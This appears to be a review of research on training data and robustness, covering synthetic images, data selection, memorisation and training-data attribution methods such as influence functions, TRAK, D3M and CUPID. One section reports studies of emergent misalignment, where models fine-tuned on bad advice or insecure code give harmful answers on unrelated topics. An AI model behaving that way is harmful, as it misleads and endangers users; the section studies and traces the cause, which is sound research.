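*SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares synthetic and real training images on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. The researchers built five alternatives to the ImageNet training set and trained the same kind of classifier on each. Two contained pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Two contained real web pictures from LAION, found by searching for images similar to ImageNet's pictures or to its class names. The fifth came from OpenImages, a human-labelled collection.

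| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Natural shifts | Artificial distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 77.9% | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Web images similar to ImageNet pictures | 59.6% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| Web images matching class names | 55.7% | 26.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenImages | 42.3% | 21.8% | 9.4% |
| Generated from ImageNet pictures | 25.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Generated from class names | 23.7% | 10.1% | 3.3% |

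The generated images gave the worst results on every test in the table. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION, and searching LAION for suitable images worked far better than generating new ones.

The generated images seem mainly to have lowered the classifiers' overall accuracy, without harming robustness in particular. Classifiers trained on images generated from ImageNet lost 55% of their accuracy under natural shifts, compared with 57% for those trained on ImageNet itself. This rough comparison doesn't measure effective robustness.

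Uneven class sizes can't explain the low scores, because the generated sets were almost perfectly balanced. The pictures generated from class names were the worst training set in the table, yet they had the highest Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality that rewards pictures that are varied and easy to recognise. They scored 19.1, compared with 12.9 for ImageNet.

The gap was smaller when Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on 11 other tasks. Classifiers first trained on pictures generated from ImageNet averaged 39.2%, compared with 41.2% for those trained on ImageNet itself. OpenImages did best, at 44.1%. ImageNet scores can therefore understate how useful generated pictures are for pretraining.

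### Choosing the less typical images

Newer image generators produce better pictures but still favour typical ones. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct for this after the images are made.

In one study, researchers split real images into two groups of about equal size. They counted an image as typical if it was the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and as varied otherwise. Generated images resembled the typical group more closely, and classifiers did worse on the varied group.

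The method then compares each generated image with real images in both groups, using

score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × similarity.

Similarity is how closely the generated image resembles a real one. Diversity is high if the generated image differs from the real one in the opposite direction from a typical example. Suppose two generated images both have a similarity of 0.9 to an unusual photograph of a horse. One is more like a typical horse than the photograph is (diversity −1), and the other differs from the photograph in exactly the opposite way (diversity +1). With α = 0.5, the first scores −0.05 and the second 0.95.

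Liu and colleagues added 3 million generated images to the real ImageNet training set and trained two kinds of classifier from scratch:

| Training images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 64.2% | 69.3% |
| Plus generated images chosen at random | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| Plus those that best match their class name | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Plus those with the highest combined score | 74.0% | 73.3% |

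Most of the gain came from simply adding generated images, and selecting them carefully added about one point or less. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, because in the team's experiments on a smaller dataset, training time rose with the number of images.

The popular method of keeping images that match their class name did worse than random selection. It kept images closer to the typical group, which strengthened the generator's existing bias.

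How much to favor diversity when selecting synthetic images depends on the generator. Selecting almost entirely by similarity worked best with an older generator that produced less realistic images, but diversity became more important with better generators and larger datasets.

Liu and colleagues also report that their selection gave the best accuracy on the OOD tests, which included sketches, cartoons and distorted photographs. But their classifiers were more accurate on ordinary images too, so the gain may be a general improvement rather than added robustness.

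### Selected or generated examples?

A team with a fixed training budget may have to choose between difficult real examples and generated ones. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared the two for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, then replaced up to 1,500 of them and repeated the training.

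They divided the OOD tests into a standard group and a challenging group, on which the model scored below 70% after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training data | SNLI | Standard OOD | Challenging OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 92.5% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| With examples the model got wrong | 92.3% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| With examples the model was unsure about | 92.8% | 80.3% | 61.1% |
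| With short, simple generated examples | 92.5% | 83.3% | 58.8% |
| With long, complex generated examples | 92.3% | 82.2% | 60.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the SNLI score by more than 7 points but made the model worse on both the standard and the challenging out-of-distribution tests. Adding uncertain real examples helped mostly on the challenging tests. Simple generated examples helped only on the standard tests, while complex ones helped on both. None of these changes brought accuracy on the challenging tests back to its level before fine-tuning.

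Labeling errors help explain why examples the model got wrong were less useful than uncertain ones. Stacey and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind and judged that 54% of those the model got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 24% of the uncertain ones. Separating hard examples from mislabeled ones is a common difficulty. For generated examples, the researchers had the model label each one eight times and kept it only if all eight answers agreed. The labels were wrong for 4% of simple generated examples and 12% of complex ones.

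It isn't clear that the generated examples filled a gap in subject matter, because examples written for the same subjects as one of the tests raised the score on that test no more than examples on other subjects did. GPT-4o-mini wrote and labelled the generated examples before it was fine-tuned, so part of their benefit may have come from preserving abilities that training on SNLI would have weakened. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, another model in the study, did better on the standard tests after fine-tuning than before.

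The complex examples also raised Gemini's accuracy on the challenging tests from 65.9% to 68.7%. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.2% for a third model, Command R, which had trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini rather than its own.

Simple generated examples widened one gap. On a test of statements that a text implies but doesn't state, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.4% with ordinary SNLI examples to 52.0% with short generated ones and 50.0% with long but simple ones. Accuracy returned to 61.4% with complex examples, for which the researchers had asked the model to connect several parts of the text.

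## What does tracing predictions back to training examples show about robustness?

Tracing predictions back to training examples shows that a model's accuracy on a rare case can depend on very few examples, sometimes only one. People and quality filters often fail to identify those examples. Researchers have used tracing to find data that made models fail on minority groups or in new conditions, and retraining without those data usually fixed part of the problem. But the traces are estimates, and some popular tracing methods are unreliable.

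Data attribution methods try to determine how a prediction would change if the developers removed a training example and trained the model again. The experiments that varied CLIP's training data measured this effect for whole kinds of picture, but a curator often wants to know about individual examples.

### Retraining on random subsets

The most direct approach is to train many models with and without each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined two quantities this way. In their notation, h is the trained model, S is the training set, and example i has the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ:

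memorisation of i = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without i]

influence of i on test example j = Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained on S] − Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained on S without i]

Here x′ⱼ and y′ⱼ are the test example's input and label. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting weights. An example has high memorisation if the model gets its label right only when it has trained on that example.

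Measuring this for each of 50,000 examples separately would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100. Any given ImageNet photograph was missing from about 600 of the models, so they could compare those with the other 1,400. They could use the same models for every photograph, so the number of training runs doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

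Suppose 95% of the models trained on a photograph of an unusual bobsled label it correctly, against 20% of the models trained without it. The photograph's memorisation is then 0.75. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly label a similar bobsled in the test set, the photograph's influence on that test image is 0.30.

### Memorised examples and the long tail

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The larger drop is a little surprising, because the memorised images include mislabelled and unrecognisable ones as well as unusual ones. Feldman and Zhang suggest this is probably because most images in a random selection are easy, so removing them has less effect on accuracy.

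The experiment tested the long-tail theory, which Feldman proposed in 2019. The theory starts from the observation that many kinds of example are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. If the training set contains only one photograph of a rare kind, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a mistake. A training method that ignores such examples will fail on the rare kinds, but memorising them means memorising the mistakes too. When there are enough real rare cases, memorising everything gives better accuracy.

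If the theory is right, there should be many pairs in which one memorised training example noticeably helps one similar test example. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class with a memorisation of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15:

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images helped | Helped by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |
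| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set, and trained new models. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from those 888 images, so the removed training images evidently helped little with the other test images.

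Some of this reflects how people built the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sessions.

The tests were also in-distribution, so they show how memorisation affects rare cases but not how it affects performance when conditions change. Sanyal and colleagues found that memorising wrong labels can do serious harm under a distribution shift. A memorisation score is no better than a difficulty score at separating mislabelled examples from useful rare ones.

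Feldman and Zhang warn that anything that limits memorisation, which may include compressing a model or shortening its training, will probably harm under-represented groups the most. Early stopping, which seemed to protect models from noisy labels, might therefore make them worse at handling rare cases.

They also tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This method found only 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for the full method, because the earlier layers had already made memorised examples look like others of their class.

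### Estimating influence without retraining

Few teams can train thousands of models, and nobody does it with large ones. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the reasoning. Give a training example z a little extra weight in the total loss, work out how the model's best parameters would shift, and then work out how that shift would change the loss on a test example:

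influence on test loss = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is the gradient of an example's loss, or its slope for each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model. If it curves sharply, one more example can't move the parameters far, because that would raise the loss on the other examples too much. A negative result means extra weight on z lowers the test loss, so the example helps.

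Suppose a model has a single parameter, the loss gradients are 2 for the test example and 6 for the training example, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −(2 × 6)/4 = −3. Removing one of n training examples is roughly the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so with 1,000 examples, removing this one should raise the test loss by about 0.003.

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier work in which the estimates differed from the results of retraining. The Hessian for a small language model with 67 million parameters would also have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, a common approximation, handles each layer separately and breaks that layer's part of the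 matrix into much smaller pieces.

A datamodel takes another route. It predicts a trained model's output on a test example z directly from the list of training examples. Most datamodels are linear, which means that they add up one number for each example in the training set D:

predicted output on z = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, over all i in D.

The number τ(z)ᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. Researchers can fit these numbers by training models on many random subsets, but TRAK, a faster estimator, gets them from gradients:

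1. Train a model and calculate, for each training and test example, the gradient of the model's log-odds of giving the right label.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to a short list of numbers, g.
3. Calculate τ(z)ᵢ = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ)g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ), where the sum runs over the training set and pᵢ is the model's confidence in the right label for training example i.
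4. Repeat with other trained models and average the results.

A training example gets a high score if its gradient points the same way as the test example's, especially if few other training examples share that direction. Examples that the model already predicts well get lower scores.

### Choosing text by its estimated effect

In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) chose training text by its estimated effect on a model, whereas most text filters select pages that resemble good writing. They divided C4 into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens and used TRAK with four small models to estimate how each piece would change the loss on three target tasks: SQuAD (questions about a passage), Jeopardy (quiz questions) and LAMBADA (completing a passage). They kept the pieces estimated to lower the average loss most, trained larger models on them and tested those models on 15 other benchmarks.

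Engstrom and colleagues compared this method with semantic deduplication and with two methods that select text resembling a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages, one using a classifier and the other importance sampling. None of the three did better than choosing text at random. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy over the 15 benchmarks was 36.3% with random text, 35.6% with the classifier and 35.2% with importance sampling. They suggest that matching a fixed source sacrifices variety for text that only looks cleaner. Using the same three target tasks for the classifier and importance sampling didn't help either.

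Text chosen by estimated effect matched what random text achieved with twice the compute. The gains were uneven, though, as averages over three benchmarks of each kind show:

| Kind of benchmark | Random text | Text chosen by effect | Random text, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
| World knowledge | 29.7% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Language understanding | 61.2% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
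| Common sense | 54.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| All 15 | 36.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the kinds of task that SQuAD and Jeopardy represent. The benchmarks were new to the method, but many of them tested familiar kinds of problem. When the team targeted LAMBADA alone, models did worse on world knowledge than models trained on random text. A team that wants a robust model would have to identify the difficult conditions and include them among its targets.

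The chosen text often looked useless. For SQuAD, it included a leather sofa advertisement that asked the reader a question, and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by sentences like "There can be adventurer soils." For Jeopardy, much of it looked like nonsense. Some of the worst-scoring pieces for SQuAD contained questions and answers, yet a model trained on the worst-scoring pieces did worse than one trained on random text. Engstrom and colleagues compare these pieces to mislabelled examples.

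This seems to contradict the earlier finding that quality classifiers raise benchmark scores. One likely reason for the difference is that C4 had already been filtered, which left less junk for a classifier to remove. Another is that the classifier here selected formal prose, which is less like benchmark questions than DCLM-Baseline's examples of good text are.

### Removing what hurts the worst group

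A team that can estimate each training example's effect on any test can also estimate its effect on worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. One of their datasets, CelebA-Age, contains 40,000 photographs of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men. A model trained on it to tell young people from old can rely partly on gender, and then makes more mistakes on the two smaller groups.

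The method needs group labels only for a small validation set. It averages the TRAK scores over the validation images in each group g, which gives a number τ(g)ᵢ for how much training example i helps that group. It then combines the groups, with more weight on those where the model's loss ℓ is high:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g), with both sums over the groups.

The method removes every training example with a negative Aᵢ. In a hypothetical case with two groups, the loss is 1.5 for old women and 0.2 for old men, so the weights are 4.48 and 1.22. A photograph that scores −0.4 for old women and +0.5 for old men has an Aᵢ of (4.48 × −0.4 + 1.22 × 0.5)/5.70 = −0.21, so the method removes it. With equal weights, its Aᵢ would be +0.05, and the method would keep it.

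The table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining. The task in MultiNLI is to determine how one sentence relates to another, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "not".

| Training data | CelebA-Age | CelebA, hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Random deletion until groups are equal | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
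| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| D3M with groups found automatically | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Balancing the groups in CelebA-Age requires deleting 30,000 photographs and knowing the group of every training image. Jain and colleagues got a better result by deleting about 10,000. Their method also helped on both Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour. By contrast, Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the hardest examples helped on Waterbirds but did harm on CelebA hair colour.

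Many of the worst-scoring photographs had wrong labels. They clustered in odd combinations, such as people labelled "young" with grey hair, some of whom were platinum blondes mislabelled as grey-haired. Deleting all photographs in the five worst combinations, without scoring them individually, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. This is a practical way to use attribution, since a person can look at five kinds of photograph and judge whether something is wrong with them. It also suggests that part of what looks like a balance problem is label noise.

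The version in the last row finds the groups by looking for validation examples whose predictions depend on a different part of the training data than the other predictions do. On ImageNet, it separated photographs of tench (a fish) held by a person from other photographs of tench. It isn't fully automatic, because for MultiNLI the researchers inspected the candidate patterns and chose which to use. Neither version can protect a group missing from the validation set.

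### Demonstrations that made a robot fail

The best test under a real change of conditions comes from robotics. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Every demonstration succeeded, so a curator had no obvious reason to remove any.

Their method runs the trained robot, records each test run as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1), and uses TRAK to estimate how strongly each demonstration pushed the robot towards the actions it took:

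influence of a demonstration = average over test runs of (R / H) × (sum of its influences on the run's actions),

where H is the number of steps in a run. A demonstration scores badly if it encouraged what the robot did in failed runs. Because failures count as evidence too, the method works even if the robot never succeeds.

In one task, a robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top. The demonstrations had equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal ones mostly had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally and dropped the stacked book, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the team removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. Both figures are rough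 because each comes from 25 attempts, but a difference of ten successes is unlikely to be chance. A rival method, which compared what the robot saw in good and bad runs, attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but didn't cause them.

In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved first. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, and sliding stopped working. The original robot failed every time, while robots trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

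Filters that scored the demonstrations' quality did badly here. They gave higher scores to the smooth, consistent sliding demonstrations than to the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations, the only ones that still worked. Quality scores did help when clumsy demonstrations were the problem, as in tying a knot.

CUPID corrected the robot's behavior only after test runs with the altered bin had failed, so it repairs known weaknesses but doesn't protect against those that testing hasn't found. It also can't help when no demonstrations are worth removing. In one simulated task, deleting almost any demonstration made the robot worse, while in another, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to train it.

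### Evidence that doesn't look relevant

Training examples can help a model on a test without resembling the test at all. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that don't contain the construction being tested. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". They trained small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used influence functions to rank every sentence by how much it supported the right choice. They then set aside sentences that contain the construction itself and trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

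In every case, across 15 constructions and five starting models, removing the sentences that supported a construction lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of 12. Removing the sentences that supported one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points but on another by only 0.3, so the sentences weren't just useful for training in general.

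Shared words explained little of this. Sentences chosen because their vocabulary matched the test mattered less, and the influential ones had only slightly more words in common with the test than random ones did. The influential sentences tended to share structure instead, meeting some of the conditions that define the construction 4.7 times as often as random sentences did.

The largest losses came on constructions the models had barely learned, including one on which they did worse than guessing, so the median loss is a better guide than the maximum. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to predict how much a text filter will harm a model's performance. A curator can protect sentences that contain a rare construction, but would have no reason to protect the ordinary-looking ones that help a model learn it.

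### Bad advice that spreads

Attribution can also trace unwanted behaviour that appears in situations far from the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked them about other topics, such as burning oil or what they would do as ruler of the world. About 45% of one model's answers were harmful.

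Removing a random fifth of the bad advice made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on just a tenth of the examples. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

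A safety classifier called WildGuard labelled every training example harmful, and removing those it scored as most harmful didn't significantly change how often the model gave harmful answers. How harmful an example looks is therefore a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. But deleting the worst fifth didn't solve the problem either, since a model trained on the remaining examples still gave harmful answers 40% of the time.

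The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering a model's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using its own. CUPID's selections, by contrast, also improved a much larger robot model, perhaps because an unsuccessful way of moving a bin will fail for any robot.

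Scoring whole examples may be too coarse. *TAME* (2026) argues for tracing emergent misalignment to individual tokens. It cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly harmful, but fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material largely didn't.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Most of these methods assume that an example makes the same difference whatever else is in the training set, so the effects of separate examples can be added together. Duplicates violate this assumption. If two near-identical photographs both teach a model to recognise a rare bird, removing only one has no effect, but removing both makes the model worse at recognising the bird. A method that adds the two separate effects will wrongly estimate that removing both changes nothing. Agia and colleagues list such interactions as a limitation of their method, particularly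 when it selects many demonstrations.

Repetition makes tracing harder in practice too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. The attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but found less than 10% of them when 50 differently worded documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the format of the test question but described other functions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Searching for matching words worked well throughout, although the invented names made that easy.

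Yu and colleagues traced the failure to averaging scores across all the tokens in a document. Only a few tokens carry the fact, and the scores of the others obscure theirs. The usual loss makes this worse, because the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that token. When the model predicts the token with 99% confidence, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with a loss based on log-odds. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised success by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one difficult setting, a basic method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them.

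Many web pages state the same fact, so standard scores for a language model's knowledge are not very reliable without such corrections. The results of DsDm, D3M and CUPID are more reliable, even though all three use TRAK, because their developers retrained the models and measured the effect.

Randomness in training is another difficulty. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that one dataset can produce many different models, and that most methods estimate only an example's effect on the average result across those models. Suppose that every training run gives a model with 80% accuracy on some group, but that without one example, half the runs give 70% and half give 90%. The average is unchanged, so the example seems unimportant, but a team that trains one model without it has an even chance of getting only 70%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues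 found handwritten digits whose removal changed the spread of results a lot and the average only a little, and confirmed this by retraining.

Estimates of which training examples influence a prediction remain uncertain even with thousands of models. When Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 twice for high-influence pairs of training and test examples, using 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

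Small changes to the data can also reorder the scores. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) tried to prove that a limited change in the data couldn't reverse which of two CIFAR-10 training images has more influence. With the ordinary way of measuring the size of a change, they couldn't rule out a reversal for any pair, though this doesn't mean every pair would reverse. With a measure based on the model's features, they could rule it out for 68.7% of pairs. But this measure treats changes in the most fragile directions as large, so the guarantee covers only small changes in those directions.

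The same work also found that self-influence, which measures how far an example's features stand apart from the rest, flagged wrong labels well. A curator who checked the 20% of training images with the highest self-influence would find 94.1% of the corrupted labels. But deleting all of these images without checking them would probably also remove some of the memorised examples that Feldman and Zhang found to be a test image's only support.
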